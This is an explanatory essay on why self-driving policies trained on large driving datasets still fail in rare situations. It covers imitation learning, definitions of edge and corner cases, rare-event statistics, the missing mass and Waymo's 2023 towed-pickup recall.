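# Why driving systems trained on large datasets still fail in rare situations

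## Learning to drive from data, and what counts as out of distribution

A self-driving car follows a driving policy, a function that turns sensor data or a description of the scene into a planned path or a control command. Programmers used to write much of that function by hand. Companies now train most of it on recordings of real driving, and it works well on ordinary roads. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

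The same kind of policy can still do something odd or dangerous in a situation that its recordings covered thinly or not at all. The situation may be one that anyone would find strange, or it may look to a person almost the same as one the car handles every day. Explaining these failures requires some knowledge of what training optimises. It also requires carefully defined terms, because people in the industry use "edge case" in contradictory ways.

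### How a policy learns from driving logs

The usual method is imitation learning, in which engineers train the policy to reproduce what expert drivers did in recorded situations. One example of the data used is *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that Waymo released for outside researchers. It contains 4,021 segments of driving logs, each 20 seconds long. The input is images from eight cameras covering the full circle around the car, the car's path, velocity and acceleration over the last four seconds, and a route command limited to straight on, left or right. The target is the path the car took over the next five seconds, stored as twenty positions, four per second. The logs include both human and autonomous driving, so the "expert" is sometimes Waymo's own software.

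City driving is hard to imitate without the route command. At a junction, the same image can precede a left turn in one log and a right turn in another, and a policy given only the image cannot match both. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces the remedy to conditional imitation learning, which adds the intended turn to the input.

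Training then comes down to making one number small. Write $x_i$ for the input of example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th point of the recorded path, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. In a simple form the number is

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \pi_\theta(x_i)_t-y_{i,t}\rVert .$$

The inner average is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one. The outer average runs over all $N$ examples. An optimiser repeatedly changes $\theta$ a little in whatever direction lowers $\hat L$. Engineers want a low expected loss, which is the average error over the whole mix of situations that produced the examples, and $\hat L$ is an estimate of it. Some systems output steering commands or write the path as text, which changes the error term but not the averaging.

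The formula does not account for danger, so it penalises a metre of error on an empty road exactly as much as a metre of error next to a cyclist. A situation that supplies one example in a million gets a millionth of the weight unless engineers raise it. The formula also allows only one good answer. If the driver in the log passed a fallen box on the left, a policy that plans an equally safe pass on the right gets a large error. Xu and colleagues object to average distance error as a test score for the same reason.

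*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists imitation and reinforcement learning as the two prominent approaches. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Guan and colleagues find it less dominant than imitation and most useful as a supplement. As with imitation, training optimises an average, here over whatever situations the simulator produces.

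Open-loop testing runs a policy on recorded driving, which the policy cannot influence. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react. In closed-loop testing, on a road or in a reactive simulator, the policy's actions determine what its cameras show next, so small errors can build on one another.

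### One network or several

Older systems split the work between modules. A perception module locates vehicles, people and lane markings, a prediction module forecasts where the road users will go, and a planning module chooses a path for the controls to follow. Engineers can inspect each module's output when something goes wrong. According to Guan and colleagues, the weakness is in how the modules fit together. A perception team can raise its detection score with little benefit to the driving, and the planner works from a summary that may leave out important information from the camera image.

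An end-to-end system learns the whole process from input to driving. In the narrow sense, it is a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands, but the term is now used much more loosely. Many of the systems that Guan and colleagues survey still use object lists, maps or forecasts internally, and are called end-to-end because developers train the parts together to improve the final plan. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said the term describes a training strategy and doesn't specify an architecture. During training, the correction for a wrong planned path passes back through the planner into the perception layers and changes both.

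Outsiders can't easily tell how closely a given robotaxi fits either description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) for scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder turns their outputs into a path, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) called this "a little more of its secret sauce". Understanding AI got few details from Waymo on how the encoder learns to represent objects, and found none on a "safety expert sub-system" that appears in a diagram by the British rival Wayve. Axios classes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as purely end-to-end. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai,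 who runs Waymo's onboard software and so is not a neutral judge, said that such systems do not meet his company's safety bar. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose developers had published too little for a comparison.

Outsiders who explain a particular robotaxi's mistake are partly guessing, and anyone who wants to study the internals of a driving policy mostly has to use research models. The choice between a modular and an end-to-end architecture may matter less in rare situations than one would expect from the debate over it. A modular system has several training distributions, while an end-to-end system has one, and a gap in any of them can affect how the car drives.

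### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

The training distribution is the set of situations that produced the training data, together with how often each one occurs. A situation is out of distribution (OOD) if it never or almost never occurs in that set. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman gives the example of engineers who collect data only on sunny days. They should expect trouble in the rain, because both the camera images and the car's response to its controls will differ.

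SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as certain streets, hours or weather. A company chooses this domain, whereas the training distribution depends on what the logs happened to contain. A street can therefore be well inside the design domain on an evening when its surface resembles nothing in the data.

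Koopman draws two clusters of training points, one from dry days and one from wet days. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both, and the policy has no basis for a response because the training data include nothing like it. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the clusters, and the policy may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet when the right response is somewhere in the middle. Engineers who have never collected data in winter can still add snow to a list of conditions to cover. The damp road is easier to overlook because they already have data for both dry and wet roads.

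The drawing has two dimensions, but Koopman warns that real systems have many more. The baseline model of Xu and colleagues takes a combined camera image of 768 by 768 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or nearly 1.8 million numbers. Nobody can tell by eye whether a new scene falls between clusters in a space with that many dimensions.

Dry pavement is sometimes slippery too, from spilled oil or sand. This is rare but still part of the driving the engineers set out to record, and their sample was too small to include it. Koopman compares it to studying a million Powerball tickets. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the grand prize, so a million tickets have roughly a 1 in 292 chance of including a winner, and someone who studied them would probably conclude that no such prize exists. The engineers have to collect data on snow somewhere else, but they are already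 in the right place to record oil on a dry road and have to wait for it or stage it.

A scene can also be out of distribution because it combines familiar things in a new way. An inventory of the objects in the training data won't reveal which combinations are missing, since every object in the scene may appear thousands of times. Just twenty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations.

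All of these contribute to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up enough driving to matter. Xu and colleagues ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find situations such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control, and kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that, or around 2,000 miles, which is about 0.03 per cent of the original driving. This figure depends on the filters' criteria, which don't include a merely damp road, for example. It therefore measures how much driving people consider difficult or unusual, not how much a given policy's data failed to cover.

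### A hand on a stop sign

Koopman's best example of a new combination involves only a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In one scene, the pole is fixed in the ground and a person rests a hand on it. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other scene, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". A car that treats the worker's sign as a fixed one will stop correctly, but then drive into the road works once the way looks clear.

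The important difference is whether the pole is a permanent part of the street. Other clues usually accompany it, but each can fail. The worker should be wearing high-visibility clothing but may not be, and the construction zone may be out of sight round a corner. A detailed map might show the permanent signs, if the car has one and it is right. Imitation training favours whichever clue matched the drivers' behaviour in the logs. If nearly every logged worker wore an orange vest, the system may learn to rely on the vest instead of on whether the pole is permanent.

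School traffic includes many stop signs whose meaning depends on context. A crossing guard's paddle means "stay stopped" only when the guard holds it out, and the sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman also raises the case of a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. More pictures of ordinary stop signs would help little with these cases, because training data already contains plenty of stop signs but few in these arrangements.

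### What counts as an edge case

In everyday use, an edge case is something rare or strange. Ed Olson, who heads the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The same article doesn't count Waymo's trouble with school buses as an edge case, because school buses are relatively common. Official definitions also rely on rarity. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes a United Nations working paper that defines an edge case as "a rare situation that still requires specific design attention". Designers may have missed such a situation, even though it comes up often enough to trouble a full-sized fleet. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, applies the term to a single rare but plausible value, such as one extreme measurement. BSI defines a rare combination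 of values separately, in *Corner case* (2020). The worker with the pole fits the first version of that definition fairly well, since it required each value on its own to be within the system's capabilities.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, even if it is common on the road. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case for a policy whose training routes avoided construction zones. He has a polemical reason for defining it this way, since he thinks companies use "edge case" to dismiss embarrassing incidents. But the definition is also sensible, because a policy's behaviour depends on its training data and not on what a bystander finds surprising.

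Koopman writes that, absent an equipment defect, any mistake shows by definition that the car met an edge case. This goes too far, because it makes the failure the only evidence that the data were thin, so "it failed because it was an edge case" explains nothing. The claim becomes useful once someone separately checks how many examples of the situation the training set held and how varied they were. Koopman also reports that retraining on a known edge case sometimes does not work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every mistake comes from a shortage of examples.

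Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, offer the start of such a check. They work on perception and prefer the term "corner case". A new sample, with sensor reading $\tilde x$ and correct label $\tilde y$, is one if and only if

$$P_{D}(\tilde x,\tilde y)\approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data. They separate a new object in an otherwise ordinary image (a semantic case) from a change to the whole image with familiar contents, such as fog (a co-variate case). A child running out from behind a parked car is dangerous, but it is no corner case if the data include such scenes. Adding the missing data ends a sample's status as a corner case. An older list of examples had traffic jams down as an anomaly, they point out, although BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that operate only in traffic jams.

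The definition leaves open how close to zero is close enough, and a fog experiment by Schmidt and colleagues shows that this matters. They took street scenes with artificial fog of three densities and scored each image by how far it lay from the clear-weather training images. The score separated foggy from clear images with an AUROC of 67.8 in the lightest fog and 98.5 in the heaviest, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. One network's accuracy at labelling the parts of the scene fell from 75.8 out of 100 in the lightest fog to 68.5 in the heaviest. Light fog was hard to detect, but it did little harm. A damp road is more worrying because it may change the image just as little but have a larger effect on braking distance.

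Applied to the same situations, the definitions give different answers:

| Situation | Rare or strange | Thin or missing in the data | Near-zero probability under the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, after training in mild weather only | No, in a snowy city | Yes | Yes, the whole image changes |
| Damp road, after training on dry and wet roads | No | Yes, if examples are few | Borderline, like light fog |
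| Invisible oil on dry pavement | Yes | Yes | No, the image looks ordinary |
| Worker holding a stop sign | No | Yes, if examples are few | Ambiguous |
| Stopped school bus, with a handful of examples in the data | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Child running out from behind a parked car, with many examples in the data | Perhaps | No | No |

The worker is ambiguous because Schmidt and colleagues count known objects in an unusual place as a corner case only for a model that is sensitive to location. The choice of definition has practical consequences for the school bus. A handful of examples raises its probability above zero but can still be far too few to learn from, and nobody would think a school bus exotic. For explaining failures, the most useful of the three tests is whether examples are sparse in the data, provided that somebody has looked at the data.

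When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot handle, it can request remote assistance. A remote person then provides information or advice, but the car still does the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a person looking through its cameras sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the remote person steers and brakes in real time. Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's real answer to edge cases, though it helps only if the car requests it.

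## What the law of large numbers says about rare events

Companies often respond to doubts about sparse examples by citing total mileage. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put Waymo's total at 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, with about 50 million more every quarter. The law of large numbers explains why luck tends to even out in a fleet's average over so many miles. But that average can settle even if the cars fail every time they meet some rare situation.

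### The theorem and its conditions

Take numbers $X_1, X_2, \dots$ that come independently from one fixed distribution with a finite mean $\mu$, and let $\bar X_n$ be the average of the first $n$. The law of large numbers is the theorem that $\bar X_n$ approaches $\mu$ as $n$ grows. In its weak form, for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, however small,

$$\Pr\left(|\bar X_n-\mu|>\varepsilon\right)\to 0 .$$

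Jacob Bernoulli needed more than twenty years to prove the case of yes-or-no outcomes, which appeared in print in 1713.

To apply the law to a car, let $X_k$ be 1 if a failure happens in mile $k$ and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the analyst cares about. Then $\bar X_n$ is the observed failure rate per mile, and $\mu$ is the true rate.

Independence means that the outcome of one mile gives no information about the outcome of another. A fixed distribution means that every mile comes from the same mix of situations and that the same system drives it. The mean is finite here because an average of zeros and ones cannot exceed 1. This condition would matter more for the average cost of crashes, because some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite mean. Their averages never settle because enormous new losses keep raising them. Real crash costs presumably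 have a ceiling, but their average can still take very long to converge.

The law also applies to the training loss $\hat L$ if engineers fix a policy in advance. But an optimiser adjusts the weights to fit the same examples that $\hat L$ averages over, so engineers measure the error again on new examples.

The law of large numbers doesn't specify how many miles a fleet must drive before its observed failure rate is close to the true rate. It also doesn't imply that an unusually good month will make up for a bad one. The bad month's failures affect the average less as the fleet drives more miles.

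### One average, many failure rates

Suppose an analyst sorts all driving into scenario classes that do not overlap and together cover every mile. Let $p_i$ be the share of driving in class $i$, and $f_i$ the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate is

$$F=\sum_i p_i f_i .$$

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, derive the same sum for failures per scenario. With enough miles, we can estimate $F$ precisely, but many different combinations of $f_i$ add up to the same $F$.

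El Español gives Waymo's rate of injury crashes as 0.67 per million miles. Suppose two policies have rates close to that, and an odd situation takes up one mile in 100 million. In ordinary driving, Policy A has 0.68 injury crashes per million miles and Policy B has 0.67. Policy A never crashes in the odd situation, while Policy B crashes every time, which adds $10^{-8}\times 1$ crashes per mile, or 0.01 per million miles. Both policies therefore have an average $F$ of 0.68 per million miles, and comparing their averages won't distinguish them, however many miles they drive.

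The extra 0.01 injury crashes per million miles would not be noticeable in a real record. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 271.3 million miles produce about 182. Chance alone typically moves a count of 182 by about its square root, or 13, while the rare situation contributes fewer than three crashes.

The average does limit the failure rate in each class. No term in the sum can be larger than the total, so $f_i\le F/p_i$. With $F$ at 0.67 per million, a class that makes up one mile in a thousand can have at most 0.67 failures per thousand of its own miles. But if a class's share of driving is smaller than $F$, here about one mile in 1.5 million, the limit is above 1, so the policy could fail on every mile in that class.

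The law also holds within a class, where the failure rate over many independent encounters approaches $f_i$. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learned components, models a separate failure probability for each kind of situation in this way. But data on a rare class accumulate slowly, because in $n$ miles the fleet drives only about $np_i$ miles in class $i$.

### How slowly a rare rate settles

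Take an event with probability $p$ per mile, which could be a failure or just an encounter with something odd, and assume that the miles are independent. The chance of driving $n$ miles without it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100 million per mile and a fleet drives 100 million miles, then $np=1$ and the chance that the fleet never sees the event is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. Another 37 per cent of such fleets would see it once and get the rate right, more or less by luck. About 18 per cent would see it twice and estimate double the true rate, and the remaining 8 per cent would estimate at least three times the true rate.

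The typical error follows from the variance. A single mile yields a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent miles add up, so the number of events $K$ has variance $np(1-p)$, and the estimated rate $K/n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rare event $1-p$ is practically 1. Dividing by $p$ gives the error relative to the true rate:

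$$\frac{\sqrt{p/n}}{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

Only $np$ matters, the number of events to expect. A relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 of them, however many miles it takes to collect them. For an event with odds of 1 in 100 million per mile, the figures are:

| Miles driven | Events to expect | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
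| 100 million | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 271.3 million | 2.7 | 6.6% | 61% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10 billion | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a pace of roughly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet would take 48 years to drive ten billion miles. For an event that happens once every thousand miles, the same fleet would reach the same precision in about four hours. A growing fleet would shorten the 48 years, but halving the error would still take four times the miles.

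When the count is zero, statisticians ask which rates a clean record makes implausible. They look for the rate at which $n$ clean miles would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting $e^{-np}=0.05$ gives

$$p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

Under the "rule of three", if no events occur in $n$ miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the event rate is about $3/n$ per mile. A hundred million miles without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of three per 100 million miles. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, not the probability that this particular rate lies below the bound. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates test mileages using the general form, which replaces the 3 with $-\ln(1-C)$ for a confidence level $C$. At 99 per cent confidence, this value is about 4.6.

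Medicine has used the rule for decades. If none of the $n$ patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the risk may still be as high as $3/n$. Researchers can also apply the rule to a subgroup, such as one age group, in which case $n$ is the number of patients in that subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

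For a driving policy, the sample size is the number of encounters with the scenario class, like the number of patients in the subgroup, and other mileage does not add to it. After ten encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent per encounter (for such small numbers the exact bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, is better than $3/n$). Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 encounters without a failure. If the fleet encounters the class once in 100 million miles, that requires 30 billion miles.

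The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gets a single estimate by starting from a flat prior, which treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible, and updating it on the data. For 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure, the mean of the updated distribution is one failure per 2,000 hours. This is a third of the rule-of-three bound, but well above the rate of zero obtained by dividing zero failures by 2,000 hours.

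### Rare for a driver, weekly for a fleet

Waymo equates 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, or 850,000 miles per lifetime. At that rate, a person encounters an event that happens on average once every million miles about once in a lifetime. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters it about four times a week and, if the events are independent, has only about one week a year without one.

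The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) used the name "law of truly large numbers" for the idea that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen" (quoted in *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*). They calculated that if a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a population of 250 million will have 250 such coincidences a day and close to 100,000 a year.

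The law of large numbers is a theorem about averages, whereas the "law of truly large numbers" is an informal observation that rare events become likely given enough opportunities. If an event has a small probability $p$ per mile, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ miles is about $1-e^{-np}$, which passes 95 per cent when $np$ reaches 3. Measuring its rate to within 10 per cent takes far more driving, with an $np$ of 100. Between those values, the fleet keeps meeting the event, but its engineers cannot accurately estimate how often it happens. At 4 million miles a week, an event with odds of 1 in 100 million per mile happens about twice a year, which is often enough to make the news regularly if it ends badly.

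The answer also depends on what counts as one trial. The same history of the "law of miracles" traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who supposed that a person notices about one thing a second for eight hours a day, or about a million things a month. One-in-a-million "miracles" should then happen about once a month. Chris Urmson did a similar calculation for driving in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, when he ran the Google project that became Waymo. He estimated that a self-driving system makes ten decisions a second, or about 1,000 a mile. At that rate, four million miles a week involve four billion decisions, so an error with odds of one in a billion per decision would happen about four times a week.

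The numbers rise further when we count any odd event rather than one chosen in advance. If a thousand different odd situations each came up once in 100 million miles, the fleet would meet one of them every 100,000 miles, or 40 times a week. The count also includes kinds of situation that have never appeared in the data. Their total probability, called the missing mass, can be substantial even when the probability of each is tiny.

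Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. They point out that fixing these "5,000-year bugs" may improve safety less than fixing a smaller number of "5-year bugs", which is right as a statement about $F$. But on 5,000 machines running around the clock, each 5,000-year bug would cause a failure about once a year. That rate is acceptable if the failure is a dropped print job, but if it is a kind of collision that every car in the fleet would repeat, the bug's small contribution to $F$ is a poor reason to leave it unfixed.

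### Average behaviour and one person's act

Averages can also be accurate for road users as a group without predicting what one of them will do. Urmson described how his team used recordings of hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to model how each kind of road user moves. Averages over groups that large can be very stable. If one in 10,000 pedestrians waiting at a red light steps out anyway, about 100 in a million will do so, give or take 10. The planner can have this frequency exactly right and still be unable to predict whether the man now standing at the kerb will step out. His posture or a glance at the traffic may change the estimate, but the car still has to choose its speed based on a probability.

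Some acts have no useful frequency. In Mountain View, California, a couple of months before Urmson's talk, one of the project's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on the road. Knowing how wheelchair users move on average would have helped little, since few of them travel in circles in a traffic lane. The car slowed down and drove on safely.

Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) gives the general rule behind this. If the software can't confidently identify something or predict how it will behave, the car slows down to gather more information, and when in doubt it stops. The rule is attractive because it requires no forecast of where the woman will go next and no data on wheelchairs and ducks.

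The anecdote is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. Urmson was presenting his own project and chose the clips. By the exact form of the rule of three, one encounter without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. The rule of slowing down also depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. If the software confidently predicts the wrong motion, the car will not slow down.

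### Two collisions with one pickup truck

All the calculations so far assume that miles are independent. What happened to two Waymo cars in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 is a clear example of how that assumption can fail. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

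A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards while driving straight ahead in a shared centre turn lane, which is not for through traffic. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had riders, and the software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of the persistent mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup.

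Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare". It had driven little more than 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall, so two collisions amount to about one per 5 million miles. The recall covered 444 driving systems. Even if 444 cars had each driven five miles in the minutes after the first collision, they would have covered only 2,220 miles. If the risk in each mile were independent, the chance of another such collision would have been about 1 in 2,250. The actual chance was far higher because the pickup was still on the road at the same angle and any other Waymo car that approached it had the same defect. Diaconis and Mosteller list hidden causes as one explanation for apparent coincidences, and shared software is an example.

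In the formula, $p_i$ was tiny for badly towed pickups and $f_i$ may have been close to 1. Waymo did not say how many times its cars had passed such a tow safely, so $f_i$ is unknown. But Waymo reported on its form that 100 per cent of its systems had the defect, so the failure was systematic and could recur wherever the same class of scene appeared.

When failures are not independent, a driving record gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate than its mileage suggests. If failures always came in pairs, $n$ miles would contain only half as many separate incidents, and the relative error would be $\sqrt{2/(np)}$. Reaching 10 per cent precision would then take twenty billion miles instead of ten billion. Clusters can be much larger than two when one event affects many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 did.

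*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a model in which failures occur independently and at a constant rate. It proposes making independence more plausible through design, for instance by using different kinds of sensor and training the software for each on separate data. For failures with a common cause, it recommends splitting the data by cause and estimating each rate separately. Other models include a parameter for dependence between failures, but rare failures, where this correction is most needed, provide very little data for estimating the parameter.

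Shared software also allows the same fix to be installed in every affected car, an advantage that human drivers lack. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished by 12 January 2024. The recall report is dated 13 February (NHTSA, 2024).

### Changing roads, changing software

An update like this one also breaks the condition that the distribution stays fixed. Each software release can change any of the $f_i$, and new roads, roadworks and seasons change the $p_i$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still consider models with a constant failure rate a useful approximation in practice.

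If the miles are independent but each mile $k$ has its own failure probability $F_k$, a weaker version of the theorem still holds, and the observed failure rate approaches the running average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_k$ as $n$ grows. This average combines different software releases and seasons, so it may not be the failure rate of any car now on the road. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from five cities and more than one version of the software. They are enough to estimate the average failure rate well, but that average is of limited help in predicting how the newest release will drive in a sixth city.

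A change in the mix of situations can alter $F$ even if the car stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of a city's driving in the colder half of the year and 9 per cent in the warmer half. If every failure happened in an adverse scenario, and the failure rate in those scenarios was the same all year, $F$ would be 56 per cent higher in the colder half.

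A driving system's clean winter record can count partly towards a claim about its safety in summer. Ignoring the record would waste expensive evidence, while counting it in full would treat the seasons as interchangeable. One compromise starts from a few modest beliefs. For example, an assessor might be 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Many detailed prior beliefs fit those figures. The method uses whichever of them gives the lowest confidence in the claim being assessed, which in this example is that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

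With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, that lowest confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Those 1,000 winter scenarios substitute for about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing.

The inputs are illustrative, so the figure of 120 for 1,000 does not apply generally. The example also covers the easier case, a move from harder conditions to milder ones. An assessor with a clean summer record would have much less reason to assume that winter will be no worse. The software stays the same throughout the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work, so their result does not cover a company that retrains its driving policy between seasons.

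## Why more data removes rare failures slowly

Even very large driving datasets lack some kinds of rare situation. Others appear a few times but barely affect the policy, because ordinary driving outweighs them in training. Collecting more data as a fleet grows helps with both problems, but far less than the volume of data suggests.

### Kinds of situation the data lack

Suppose engineers sort recorded situations into kinds, and the next recording has probability $p_i$ of showing kind $i$. After $n$ independent recordings, the missing mass is

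$$M_n=\sum_{i\ \text{not yet seen}}p_i .$$

The missing mass is the chance that the next recording will show something new. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

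Simple counting is useless here, since it gives every unseen kind a frequency of zero. The Good–Turing estimate instead uses the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, $S_n$:

$$M_n\approx\frac{S_n}{n}.$$

If we remove one recording from the data, the remaining $n-1$ recordings lack its kind of situation exactly when that kind occurred only once. The share of these one-offs therefore estimates how often a new recording will show a kind that the data lack. If a million recordings include 3,000 one-offs, about 0.3 per cent of future recordings will show a new kind.

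The estimate does not work for every distribution. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate's relative error becomes small for heavy-tailed distributions, in which frequencies fall roughly as a power law. This does not happen for geometric distributions, in which the probability of each kind is a fixed fraction of the one before. Long-tailed driving data presumably resemble the heavy-tailed distributions.

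A bigger difficulty is that engineers have to decide for themselves what counts as one kind of situation. If they treat every stopped school bus as the same kind, it soon occurs twice and drops out of $S_n$. If they separate the buses by lighting, road layout and where the children are standing, many of the same recordings become the only example of their kind, and the estimate rises. Successive clips from one drive are also not independent. A burst water main that fills five clips would be counted as five sightings even though the fleet met it once, so engineers should count encounters rather than clips.

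### How slowly the missing mass shrinks

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $i$-th most common kind has probability $p_i=c\,i^{-\beta}$. If the list of kinds is endless, the exponent $\beta$ must be above 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. Values closer to 1 mean a heavier tail.

After $n$ recordings, the data will usually include the kinds for which $np_i$ is well above 1 and lack those for which it is well below 1. The border is near the kind $i^*$ with $np_{i^*}=1$, so $i^*$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/\beta}$. The missing mass is roughly everything beyond the border:

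$$M_n\approx\sum_{i>i^*}c\,i^{-\beta}\;\propto\;(i^*)^{1-\beta}\;\propto\;n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1.25$ the exponent is $-0.2$, so ten times the data cuts the missing mass by a factor of only $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. A tenfold cut takes 100,000 times the data. A company with a million miles of logs would need 100 billion miles, which would take about 500 years at Waymo's 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. With a lighter tail, at $\beta=2$, a tenfold cut takes 100 times the data. The right value of $\beta$ for driving depends on how engineers define the kinds, so 1.25 is only an illustration.

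Engineers can estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from their data, sooner than they can collect enough data to make it small. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives a convergence rate for the Good–Turing estimate of about $n^{-0.4}$ at $\beta=1.25$. Ten times the data would make the estimate 2.5 times as precise but reduce the missing mass by a factor of only 1.6.

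The same power law implies that most kinds in the data have very few examples. Because $M_n$ is the chance that the next recording adds a new kind, summing these chances over the recordings so far gives the number of kinds collected, about $\beta nM_n$. By the Good–Turing formula, $nM_n$ of these kinds occur exactly once, which is a share of $1/\beta$, or 80 per cent at $\beta=1.25$.

### The heavy tail safety ceiling

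Developers usually improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail of surprises could keep this process from ever reaching acceptable safety. He called this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling.

His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), give the example of a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles on average and whose developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they see only about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

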